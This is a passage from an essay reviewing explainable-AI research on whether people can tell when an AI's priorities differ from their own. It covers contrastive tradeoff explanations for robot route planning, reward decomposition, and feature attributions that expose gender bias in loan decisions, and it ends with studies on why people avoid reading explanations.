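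The adviser that shared the participant's reasons but reached the opposite decision also lost its lead. Compared with the first part of the experiment, the balance shifted by 12.9 points towards the adviser that matched the participant on both reasons and decision, although no adviser was clearly ahead in the new tasks. This makes sense if people like to hear a different view but don't want an adviser to act on it for them. The change may also have come from the new tasks, or from participants having to rely on a short recap and their memories of the advisers.

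People with stronger priorities were more likely to refuse help with drafting. Of the third of participants whose scores on the competing values were closest together, 16% refused, compared with 41% of the third whose scores were furthest apart. People with strong priorities may have expected the advisers to get those priorities wrong, or they may just prefer to write their own messages.

### What the choice of adviser cannot show

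Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred and whether they would use one, but not whether they noticed a mismatch in values. Participants could have chosen an adviser whose reasons differed from their own because they missed the difference, or because they noticed it and wanted a new perspective. When 95 participants explained their overall favourite, 31 wrote that it matched their own thinking, values or choices. Twelve of those 31 had picked the adviser that recommended the decision they favoured but justified it with the value they ranked lower. Some of them may have meant only that they liked its decisions.

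To select replies for the main experiment, the researchers first had 42 other people read them and judge which of two named values each one emphasized. They required at least 85% of these judgements to be correct. The chosen replies were therefore clear, but the test doesn't measure how often people recognize the values behind the advice they usually receive. The researchers had told the language model to argue from a single value throughout each reply, which ordinary advice rarely does.

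In a second test, which is more informative about everyday advice, the same people compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option for different reasons. They rated how different the reasons were from 1 (the same) to 5 (clearly different). The average rating was 3.02, and only 24% of ratings were 4 or 5. People could usually identify the value behind a single reply when given two values to choose from, but they often saw little difference between two arguments for the same decision.

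Real differences may be even harder to see. The researchers had looked for dilemmas between sharply opposed values. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that sorted the dilemmas, found such a conflict in only 57 of 200 everyday cases. Most of the others involved more similar values, such as caring for one person and keeping a family secure.

Researchers could use the same advisers to test directly whether people notice a value disagreement. They would ask participants after each reply whether the adviser had put the right value first, then use d′ to score the answers against the questionnaire. The adviser that recommends skipping the party for Maya's sake would be especially useful, because it shares the priorities of a participant who puts friendship first and disagrees only about what would be good for the friendship. If that participant objected to the adviser's values, they would be making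 the same mistake Luis would make if he blamed the AI's threshold for a disagreement about his chance of having strep.

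## Explanations that show what was given up

Each adviser in Park and colleagues' experiment argued from a single value, so a reply that recommended Maya's party did not need to mention how going might hurt the presentation. A contrastive explanation can state both what is gained and what is given up. For the parent with the job offer, it might read: "You could keep 500 hours a year with your family by staying in your old job. However, you would earn $15,000 less. The extra hours are not worth the lost pay." A parent who values an hour with the family at $50 can see the disagreement at once, because 500 hours are worth $25,000 to them. They can also work out that the advice is based on valuing an hour at no more than $30.

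Researchers have built explanations like this for robots and planning software. Some of their experiments come closer than most to testing whether people notice a difference in priorities.

### How software can find the tradeoff

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that crosses an office building. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results.) The robot should arrive quickly, avoid obstacles and keep out of private areas. These objectives can conflict, since the most direct route may run through cluttered corridors and past people's desks.

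The designers first decide how to measure each objective. Travel time has an obvious unit. They measure collisions by the expected number per trip, so 0.4 means an average of two collisions in every five trips. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so they assign penalties to private and semi-private areas. A penalty total would mean little to a user, so the explanation reports how many places the robot would pass through intrusively.

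The planning software then adds the objectives into a single cost and picks the plan with the lowest total:

cost = (k₁ × travel time) + (k₂ × expected collisions) + (k₃ × intrusiveness)

The numbers k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the weights. Doubling k₂ would make the robot accept longer detours to avoid obstacles.

To explain its choice, the software takes each objective in turn and looks for a plan that does better on it. For travel time, it sets a target some minutes below the chosen plan's time. Among the plans that meet the target, it looks for the one that does best on collisions and intrusiveness. It considers only undominated plans, meaning those that no other plan matches on every objective and beats on at least one. A dominated plan wouldn't help show the weights, because anyone would reject it whatever their priorities. All but eight of the Denver bullets were dominated in this way.

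The software fills in a template with what the alternative would improve and by how much, then what it would make worse and by how much. The template ends with the judgment that the improvement "is not worth" the deterioration. If no plan could do better on an objective, the software reports that the chosen plan is already the best possible on that objective, so the user knows there was no tradeoff to consider.

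The explanation is faithful because the software generates it from the same objectives and weights that produced the recommendation. A chatbot could write sentences in the same form, but they would not show that it had compared the two options in that way.

### What a refusal implies

In Sukkerd and colleagues' example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes faster because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If the two routes are equally intrusive, the robot must be counting each expected collision as at least as bad as 5 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5, minutes of travel. The template doesn't include this figure, but a user can work it out and decide whether it is reasonable. They can also just ask whether they would accept 0.4 more expected collisions to save 5 minutes.

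A second rejected route can set an upper limit. Suppose the robot also rejects a route that would take 3 more minutes and avoid 0.1 collisions. Each avoided collision is worth at most 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 minutes. The invented figures below show how people with different priorities would rank these routes, with collisions converted into minutes.

| Route | Time | Expected collisions | Cost if a collision counts as 5 minutes | Cost if it counts as 20 minutes | Cost if it counts as 40 minutes |
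|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 15 min | 0.2 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
| Faster | 10 min | 0.6 | 13 | 22 | 34 |
| Slower | 18 min | 0.1 | 18.5 | 20 | 22 |

The recommended route is best for a robot that treats a collision as equivalent to 20 minutes of travel. Someone who counts it as 5 minutes would prefer the faster route, and someone who counts it as 40 would prefer the slower one. Both could tell from the explanation that they disagree with the robot, even though it never states the robot's figure. A user whose figure was 14 would agree with this recommendation but might disagree with the robot about another building.

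How much an explanation reveals depends on which alternative it mentions. If the only rejected route saved 5 minutes but added four collisions, the user would learn only that avoiding a collision is worth at least 1.25 minutes, which few people would dispute. A designer could make any recommendation look good by comparing it with a terrible alternative. Searching for alternatives that improve each objective with the least sacrifice in the others helps prevent this. But the designer still chooses the size of the improvement, and Sukkerd and colleagues note that a very small one can produce alternatives too similar to the recommendation to be informative.

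The calculation is also harder when the routes differ in several ways. If the faster route also passed through private offices, the robot might have rejected it mainly for that reason, and might accept less than 12.5 minutes of delay to avoid a collision. The user could still judge the overall trade-off, but could no longer work out from one rejected route how much delay the robot would accept to avoid a collision.

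### Whether people noticed the mismatch

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations with 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a cost profile, a list of prices for the objectives, such as $1 for every second of travel. They looked at three maps, each showing a route the robot proposed, and judged whether each route was the best available according to their prices. The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with different prices in the rest. There were 16 profiles, each with three scenarios, and participants made 297 judgments in total.

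Everyone saw the route on the map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Half of the participants also saw the contrastive explanation, which described one to three alternatives. To make sure people understood their prices, the researchers had them calculate the total cost of each proposed route, with a calculator if they wanted one.

The explanations helped considerably. The paper reports that people who saw them were "3.8 times more likely" to be correct, but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). A rise in accuracy from 44% to 75% multiplies the odds by about 3.8 but the probability of being correct by only 1.7.

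These percentages come from the researchers' regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer for a typical participant and scenario. This value is 0.75 for a suitable route without an explanation. An unsuitable route lowers it by 1.01, and an explanation raises it by 1.34. For an unsuitable route with an explanation, the value is 0.75 − 1.01 + 1.34 = 1.08, which corresponds to odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a 75% chance of noticing that the route is unsuitable. The same arithmetic gives the other rates below. The measure d′ shows how well people distinguished unsuitable routes from suitable ones.

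| | Rejected an unsuitable route | Rejected a suitable route | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 44% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Explanation | 75% | 11% | 1.9 |

People with explanations caught more real mismatches and raised fewer false alarms, so the explanations did more than make them suspicious. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 2.0 to 7.1. If the other regression values stay the same, that range would put the detection rate with an explanation between 61% and 85%.

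Without explanations, people missed more than half of the cases where the robot's priorities differed from theirs. They were also about as confident in their answers when the priorities differed as when they matched, so they could not have relied on doubt to notice a difference. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The experiment doesn't show that explanations are especially good at exposing mismatches. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in benefit between unsuitable and suitable routes, so their final regression assumes the same odds ratio for both. The figures in the table depend on that assumption. A larger experiment might find that explanations help more with one kind of route than the other.

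### Why real priorities are harder to check

Like the parent's offer letter, the price list gave participants a fixed standard to check against. Few people have prices in mind for collisions or private offices, and someone who is unsure might take the words "not worth" as guidance about what to value. Participants had no reason to do so, since the researchers had told them to apply the listed prices.

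The price list also turned the task largely into arithmetic. Participants with an explanation could add up the cost of each alternative and compare it with the cost of the robot's route, while those without one had to find a better route on the map and estimate its collisions and travel time. The benefit may therefore have come from seeing the alternatives and their figures, not from learning why the robot had rejected them. Showing a third group the same alternatives in a plain table would have tested this.

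Even a careful participant could miss a mismatch, because the explanation lists only a few alternative routes. If one of them is cheaper at the user's prices, the robot's route cannot be the best, but if none is, an unlisted route may still be better.

All participants took the robot's forecasts as given, so the experiment had no case like Luis's, in which the weights match but the AI has a fact wrong. A user who knows that a corridor is empty on Fridays, and that the faster route would therefore add almost no collisions, would object to the recommendation while sharing the robot's priorities exactly. The format should help here too, because the user can dispute the figure of 0.4 separately from the weights. But participants never had to decide whether an objection concerned the forecast or the weights.

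The robot also had only three objectives, all of which its designers could count or score. Its weights were linear, so the tenth minute of delay counted as much as the first. For someone whose meeting starts in 12 minutes, an increase in delay from 10 to 15 minutes is much worse than one from 20 to 25, so that person would not trade minutes against collisions at a fixed rate. Similarly, the parent may tolerate losing one evening a week but not five.

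Later researchers have kept the assigned preferences but made the mismatches subtler. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a study in which participants read a traveller's profile and choose between two travel plans. One plan gives up something the traveller wants. In half the cases, it offers something else in the profile in return, and in the other half, it offers something the traveller doesn't care about. For example, it might swap a central hotel for one with a pool when the traveller never swims. This is a useful test because an explanation that lists a gain next to every loss could make a bad exchange look balanced.

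### Splitting a score by objective

Reward decomposition shows a tradeoff by dividing each option's score among the objectives. Researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. The software normally estimates one total for each action. With reward decomposition, it makes a separate estimate for each type of reward and adds them up:

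Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the software expects from taking action a in situation s, and each term on the right covers one type of reward. A chart can show a bar for each term. In the route example, the recommended route's cost of 19 would split into 15 for time and 4 for collisions, and the faster route's cost of 22 would split into 10 for time and 12 for collisions. A user could see that the faster route is better by 5 on time but worse by 8 on collisions.

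The bars don't show why the faster route's collision cost is 12. It could be 0.6 collisions at 20 minutes each or 1.2 collisions at 10 minutes each. A user who thinks 12 is too high can't tell whether to dispute the forecast or the weight. Sukkerd and colleagues' template avoids this problem by giving the number of collisions before any weight is applied.

An early experiment shows how easily people can confuse value disagreement with factual error. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people watch software control a tank in a simple strategy game and choose what to attack. Participants saw reward bars, maps of what most influenced the software's choices, both, or neither, and then described how it made decisions. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither.

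Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the software was "paranoid" about harming its own side. It predicted large penalties for friendly damage even when it attacked enemies. During training, it had sometimes attacked at random and hit its allies. It no longer did this when participants watched it, but its estimates still included those accidents. The paranoia was therefore a factual error about what would happen. Yet the participant who described it best wrote that the software "so heavily weighted potential damage to allies", which sounds like a statement about its priorities.

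Other experiments directly tested whether people could identify an AI's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained several versions of software to drive on a simulated highway or play Pacman. One version of the driving software, for example, earned the most points for speed, and another for staying in the right-hand lane. For each pair of objectives, participants said which one the software prioritized. Reward bars improved their answers in both games.

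People had more trouble ranking priorities of similar weight. One driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw no bars ranked its objectives correctly 18% or 26% of the time, depending on which moments of driving they watched. Those who saw bars did so 44% of the time, or 55% if the researchers had also picked out moments when the choice of action mattered most. Many people would presumably miss a similarly modest difference between an AI's weights and their own.

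Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added a contrast. Their videos showed what happened after the driver's chosen action alongside what would have happened after its second-best one. In the main experiment, with 115 participants, people identified the driver's priorities correctly in these shares of comparisons:

| What participants saw | Correct |
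|---|---|
| Neither bars nor contrast | 31% |
| Contrast video | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| Both | 64% |

A second experiment with 49 participants gave almost the same results for the three explanations. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the bars and videos complement each other, since the bars show the software's expected gain and the videos show the consequences. But the group with both explanations also saw bars for the rejected action, while the group with bars alone saw them only for the chosen one. Much of the improvement might have come from those extra bars, which show what the driver gave up.

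Participants in the second experiment tried all three explanations, and 53% ranked the combination last, although it had helped them most. One found it "too confusing". Confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups in either experiment. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) also separates whether people prefer an explanation from whether it works. A company that chose its explanations based on what users liked could easily discard the one that best showed its system's priorities.

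Identifying what an AI puts first is only part of noticing a value disagreement. None of these participants had to compare the driver's priorities with their own. They also answered questions that named the objectives, whereas the parent would first have to realize that the chatbot's advice involved family time.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that contrastive explanations are designed to persuade. They give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, and they compare each alternative only with the recommendation. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what you should do and why, while Prudence asks what you are considering and then offers evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred,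 only three chose Bluster.

Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". One example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, then lets the doctor explore each one and make the diagnosis. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it might list the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against.

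The charge of persuasion fits some contrastive explanations better than others. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) tested sentences such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." This compares the action with its alternatives but mentions only an advantage. If the shortest route also carried a higher risk of hitting a cyclist, the user wouldn't find out. In a study of 100 people, this kind of sentence raised their ratings of how well they understood the explanations and how much they trusted them. Sukkerd and colleagues' template is also built to justify the recommendation, but it has to include what the rejected plan would have done better, which gives the user a basis for objecting.

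An experiment supports part of Miller's argument. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it showed evidence for and against each hypothesis than when it gave a recommendation. People shown the evidence also ignored good advice slightly more often. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the approach helps people act on their own values.

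In principle it should, for the same reason as Jeffrey's proposal to report only probabilities. But values can still enter through what the system leaves out. If the skin tool removed melanoma from the list whenever its probability fell below 5%, a doctor who would want a biopsy at 2% would have no recommendation to reject and might not think of melanoma at all.

Miller doesn't claim that evaluative AI would tell people what they or others value. A table in the paper compares evaluative AI, which Miller proposes, with four other kinds of decision support, and lists all five as failing to help with stakeholders' values. It does list evaluative AI as helping people make tradeoffs, since they can compare any two options.

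The approach also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests that the extra work makes most sense when the stakes are high and there is time to explore. Someone choosing a cancer treatment may welcome a list of arguments on both sides, but few people planning deliveries would want one for every route.

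*Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) applies Miller's idea to choices between outcomes. It studies software that repeatedly offers a person two options, such as two battery designs, and learns what the person wants from the answers. The explanation is a table with "why" and "why not" columns for each option and no recommendation. To fill it in, the software slightly varies each option and checks which outcomes most affect its current estimate of the person's preferences. An outcome that matters more for option A than for option B becomes a reason to choose A.

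Five AI researchers tested the method by making ten choices without explanations, then ten with them. Their task was to find options that scored well on the first three of four outcomes. Their average score was 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them, the same as a simulated chooser that never made a mistake. Because everyone used the explanations second, practice may account for some of the gain. The outcomes were meaningless numbers from an artificial problem, and participants were told which ones to value. The experiment suggests that such a table can help people pursue a goal they already have, though five participants are too few to say how much.

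### The same format used to reduce complaints

Explanations of what was given up can also get people to accept a decision. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, studied software that divides something among several people, such as storage space or seats at a wedding. In one example, Alice asks why the software left her bed out of a shared storage depot. The software calculates that including her bed would mean removing Bob's. Bob values his space at 4 and Alice values hers at 2, so the change would lower the total value by 2.

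The researchers tested whether such explanations made people more satisfied with a decision and less inclined to complain. They gave 207 computer science students deliberately unfavourable results and then one of three explanations. The full explanation listed everyone's gains and losses, and the short one gave only the change in the total. The third was "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated."

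In the storage task, people's desire to complain initially averaged 4.3 out of 5. It fell to 3.0 among those who read the full explanation but only to 4.1 among those who read the apology. Satisfaction rose from 1.5 to 2.8 with the full explanation and barely changed with the apology. Results in the other tasks were broadly similar.

A fall in complaints can be a good result. Alice may have assumed that there was room for her bed, and learning about Bob's could correct that factual error. But the software in the storage task maximized only the total value of the stored items. Someone who thinks everyone should get at least one item into the depot disagrees with that goal. A good explanation would give them a better reason to complain, which the study would have counted as a failure.

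The short explanation also reduced the desire to complain, even though it left out who would gain and who would lose. When the software assigned tasks to workers, that desire fell to 2.7 with the short explanation and 2.9 with the full one. People can evidently become more accepting of a decision without seeing the tradeoff behind it.

An explanation that reveals value disagreements should reduce complaints from people who share the system's goal and increase them from people who don't, so the two effects can cancel out in the total number of complaints. With equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable routes, the overall rejection rate in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment would have risen only from 38% to 43%, and anyone who saw only that rate could have concluded that the explanations made little difference.

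## Explanations that show which inputs counted

A user who wants to know whether they share a robot's priorities has to decide how many minutes of delay a collision is worth. Some value disagreements are easier to notice. If a loan officer believes that a borrower's sex should never affect a credit decision, a chart that shows any penalty for being female reveals a conflict. A feature attribution couldn't show Ana the AI's threshold, but it can show users that the AI counted something they think should not count.

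Showing which inputs counted works best for people who object to an input being used at all. Someone who would give the input some weight, such as a judge with a view on how youth should affect criminal risk scores, also needs to know how much it counted and in which direction.

### Inaccurate or unacceptable

The loan officer might object to the penalty for either of two reasons. They might think it is inaccurate because women with the same finances repay as reliably as men. That would be a factual error, which repayment records could confirm or rule out. Or they might think lenders should not penalize anyone for their sex, even if the pattern is real. That is a value disagreement, and it would remain whatever the records showed. The "even if" question separates the two: "If women with these finances did default more often than men, would you still object?"

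*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which people tended to dislike an AI's use of gender or race. Their views shifted when researchers told them that these inputs made the AI more accurate, which suggests that part of the objection was factual. Views could also change when people learned that removing the inputs can lead to worse outcomes for marginalized groups. People who changed their minds for that reason seem to have cared more about how those groups fared than about whether the AI used gender or race.

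When people object to an input, their comments often don't make clear whether they are disputing a fact or a value. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants considered features such as gender, marriage and age "not useful, necessary, or relevant" to an AI's decision. Saying that a feature isn't useful is a factual claim that it doesn't improve the prediction, but saying that it isn't relevant could mean either that or that the feature shouldn't influence the decision, which is a value judgment.

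A study with a fixed answer key can't separate the two objections either. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a British experiment in which people judged whether AI-assisted credit decisions were correct. In one of the five cases, the algorithm made an error that the regulator calls "overreliance on one feature". A participant who thought the feature deserved that much weight would be marked wrong. One version of the explanation also included a rule, which most attributions omit, for approving applicants who had no debt-collection accounts and no late payments in the past two years. This gives the applicant a standard to dispute as well as a list of influential inputs.

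### Gender and women's colleges

A disputed input may appear in an explanation as a proxy, which is another input correlated with it. For example, an AI that isn't given an applicant's gender can still penalize women if it penalizes people who attended women's colleges.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice both kinds of bias. Its 350 participants saw profiles from a small-loans website and predicted whether each applicant would repay on time. Some profiles listed the applicant's gender, while others listed their college instead. In each set of ten profiles, the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw bars showing how much each input had pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment.

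After the first ten profiles, participants learned that the AI had favoured men. Some of those who saw colleges also received a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more profiles. The table shows how each change affected whether people recognized the AI as unfair and how equally they treated men and women in their own predictions.

| Change | Recognition of unfairness | Equal treatment of men and women |
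|---|---|---|
| Adding bars, when profiles listed gender | Rose | Fell |
| Adding bars, when profiles listed colleges | No clear change | Fell |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges' link to gender, without bars | Rose | No clear change |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges' link to gender, with bars | Rose | Rose |

The bars helped people notice bias based directly on gender, but not gender bias that came indirectly from applicants' colleges. Participants who saw a negative bar for a women's college tended to take it as information about the college. One wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Another, who had learned about the bias but not about the colleges, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't "know how to discern that from these charts". Once participants knew about the link between college and gender, some objected to the negative weight on women's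 colleges and overruled predictions because of it.

Noticing the bias did not by itself lead people to resist it. Even when the profiles listed gender, people who saw the bars predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people who saw no bars. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped participants rationalize the AI's predictions. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". This person took the penalty as evidence about who repays, and so treated a possible value disagreement as a factual question and deferred to the AI.

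This participant was right according to the study's data. The researchers had added genders to real loan records so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. The penalty was therefore accurate, and the bars raised participants' accuracy while making their predictions less equal. Anyone who refused to hold gender against an applicant could expect to score worse.

A test of value disagreement needs an accurate penalty, and participants need to know it is accurate. But the disclosures described only the AI's predictions, not how often women repaid. When the survey asked whether the AI was "fair across different genders", a participant could say no because they thought the penalty was inaccurate for women or because they thought it was wrong to use even if accurate. The researchers could have told participants the real repayment rates and asked again.

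The disclosures may have worked partly because some participants followed an instruction instead of their own values. The message about the bias stated that decision-makers "should follow the 80% rule", under which the acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the advantaged group. People who had both the bars and the disclosures also did not treat men and women significantly more equally than people who had neither, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the bars.

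Software might be able to identify proxies for the user. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, propose explanations that name the features acting as "unjustified proxies" and demonstrate them on German credit data. Their method compares people from different groups who have the same aptitude, a property that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership. Someone still has to decide what counts as aptitude. If one loan officer thinks an unbroken work history shows reliability and a colleague thinks it mostly shows who stayed home with children, they will disagree about whether work history is an unjustified proxy.

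### Fairer decisions or different errors

People who object to an input may overrule the AI more often without correcting more of its mistakes. Texas McCombs reported this result from an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which 600 participants each read 14 biographies of teachers and professors. All participants saw the same AI predictions of each person's occupation. The AI made six stereotyped errors, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group saw highlighting from a model that relied on gendered words, another saw highlighting from a model that relied on words about the job, such as "research", and a third saw no highlighting.

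Accuracy was between 57% and 60% in all three groups, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gendered words cut that gap from about 19 points to 9.7, partly by reducing mistakes about women and partly by increasing mistakes about men. That is an improvement for someone who wants men and women to bear the errors equally, but not for someone who wants the AI's mistakes corrected.

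Highlighting words about the job had the opposite effect. Participants rated this AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the one that used gendered words, although both made the same stereotyped mistakes. The gaps between men and women were also wider than with no highlighting. An attribution can thus reassure people who care about outcomes when they should be worried, because an acceptable list of inputs doesn't show who bears the errors. The list is even less helpful if a company has altered it to hide a sensitive input.

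An explanation could instead show the unequal results directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) designed a chart that shows how much an AI's performance differs between ethnic groups and how much each input contributes to the difference. They tested it with 48 people who decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates. They generated the charts with random numbers to control how biased the AI appeared, and balanced its recommendations so that it favoured neither group.

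They report that people who saw the charts showed significantly less ethnic bias than when they decided alone, and marginally less than when they saw only the AI's recommendations. But each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with recommendations and charts, and the number of cases affects the measure of bias. The researchers measured bias as the absolute difference between each person's rates of denying parole to Black and white candidates. Even someone with no bias will show a difference by chance after deciding only four cases from each group, and that difference will tend to shrink as the number of cases increases. The last column shows the average difference for people who decided every case by tossing a coin.

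| | Cases per person | Average difference in denial rates | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of cases would not distort their results. But the figures match the coin tosses so closely that they provide little evidence that the charts reduced bias. The idea is still promising, and an experiment with equal numbers of cases would test it fairly.

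The designers of such a chart also make a value choice when they decide which inequality to show. Daish and colleagues chose the share of the AI's predictions of reoffending that prove correct. An AI could do equally well on that measure for both groups and still recommend denying parole to more people in one of them, if the groups' reoffending rates differed. A user who objected to the unequal denials would not see them in the chart.

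### An objection that costs money

In Chan's loan experiment, participants could lose part of their pay by acting on an objection. *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes how 2,512 people reviewed pairs of real requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could fund only the safer borrower, as the AI recommended, or override it and approve both. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid.

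According to a summary of Chan's paper, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when explanations showed that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk score. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most people still followed the AI. They may have seen nothing wrong with the penalty for race and gender, or disliked it but cared more about repayment.

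Chan's experiment comes closer than the others to showing which objection people had. Participants who saw the penalty were more likely to override the AI even when Chan controlled for their estimates of its future performance, which they had a financial incentive to get right. That points to a value disagreement, but it isn't conclusive, because someone can trust an AI in general and still think it has misjudged a particular borrower.

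### Explanations people avoid

Many participants chose not to see what the AI had penalized. About 80% chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely than the others to avoid the explanation, and the gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

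The preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), includes a version in which the borrowers differed in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, instead of in race and gender. In that version, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. People with money at stake apparently avoided explanations because they might have to choose between the bonus and their idea of fairness, and not just to save themselves some reading.

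People may therefore avoid reading an explanation because it would reveal a value conflict. Someone who avoids it for fear of finding discrimination already partly suspects a disagreement, but never learns whether it exists or how large it is. But the bonus explains only part of the avoidance. The published figures imply that about 45% of the people on a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, even though they had nothing to lose by reading it. Many of them may not have been interested.

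Experiments that show everyone the explanation can therefore overstate how many people would notice a conflict in practice. If only 45% of the users in Sukkerd and colleagues' robot study had opened the explanation, and the rest had done as well as people without one, the group as a whole would have rejected about 58% of the unsuitable routes instead of 75%. That percentage could be lower still if the people who most needed the explanation were the least likely to open it.

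People do not readily excuse this kind of ignorance. Chan let participants reduce the earnings of others whose bonuses depended on repayment and who had followed a biased recommendation. The average penalty was 13.3% of earnings, and penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. A company might discourage its loan officers from avoiding explanations by recording whether they opened them, though some would no doubt open them without reading them.

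### Explanations people undervalue

People can also pass up a useful explanation when guilt gives them no reason to avoid it. In Chan's second experiment, which removed the conflict over fairness, participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI labelled the loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation that would show whether this was the reason.

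They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because only the explanation could show whether the gap had caused the high-risk label. If so, participants could now discount the label; if not, the warning still stood. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when the researchers walked them through this reasoning.

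This experiment involved a factual error, but people could undervalue explanations of an AI's priorities in the same way. A parent who is sure that an hour with the family is worth $50 may feel no need to read why the chatbot recommended the new job. Yet that certainty would let them spot a disagreement if the explanation showed that the chatbot had valued the hour at $20.

### Asking why an AI made a moral choice

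People don't always avoid explanations that touch on their values. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) reports two experiments, run with three colleagues, on whether people want to know why an AI made a moral decision. Participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident. In the moral version it had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and in the neutral version it could only damage property. Participants said what they would do, saw what the AI chose, and could then click to see an explanation. Clicking was free, and everyone had to wait a minute and a half whether they clicked or not.

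Between 85% and 88% of people clicked, with no significant difference between moral and neutral decisions in either experiment. The moral scenarios left little room to dispute the facts, so participants who would have spared the other group mostly disagreed with the AI about values. The share who asked for an explanation in each situation was as follows:

| | Neutral, agreed with AI | Neutral, disagreed | Moral, agreed with AI | Moral, disagreed |
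|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (393 people) | 84% | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| Second experiment (492 people) | 79% | 91% | 85% | 87% |

The first experiment suggested that people avoid explanations when an AI contradicts their moral judgement. But only 50 participants faced such a contradiction, and the pattern did not recur in the second experiment, which balanced agreement and disagreement. In that experiment, people who disagreed with the AI were, if anything, more likely to ask why.

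What people wanted from the explanation mattered more than whether the decision was moral. In the second experiment, participants who said they wanted an accurate understanding clicked more often, and those who cared more about defending their own judgement clicked less often. The link with defensiveness looked stronger among people who disagreed with the AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Moral scenarios made people more defensive on average but did not reduce the total number of clicks.

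Hüholt's participants may have been more willing to look at explanations than Chan's because they had nothing at stake. They were bystanders to an imaginary accident, so no explanation could cost them a bonus or force them to change a decision. The experiments also differed in many other ways, including how much effort the explanations took to read. But if the stakes matter, the timing of an explanation will too. A parent who has already accepted a new job has more to lose than one who is still deciding if they learn how little weight the chatbot's advice gave to their evenings.

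## Comparing the AI's priorities with one's own

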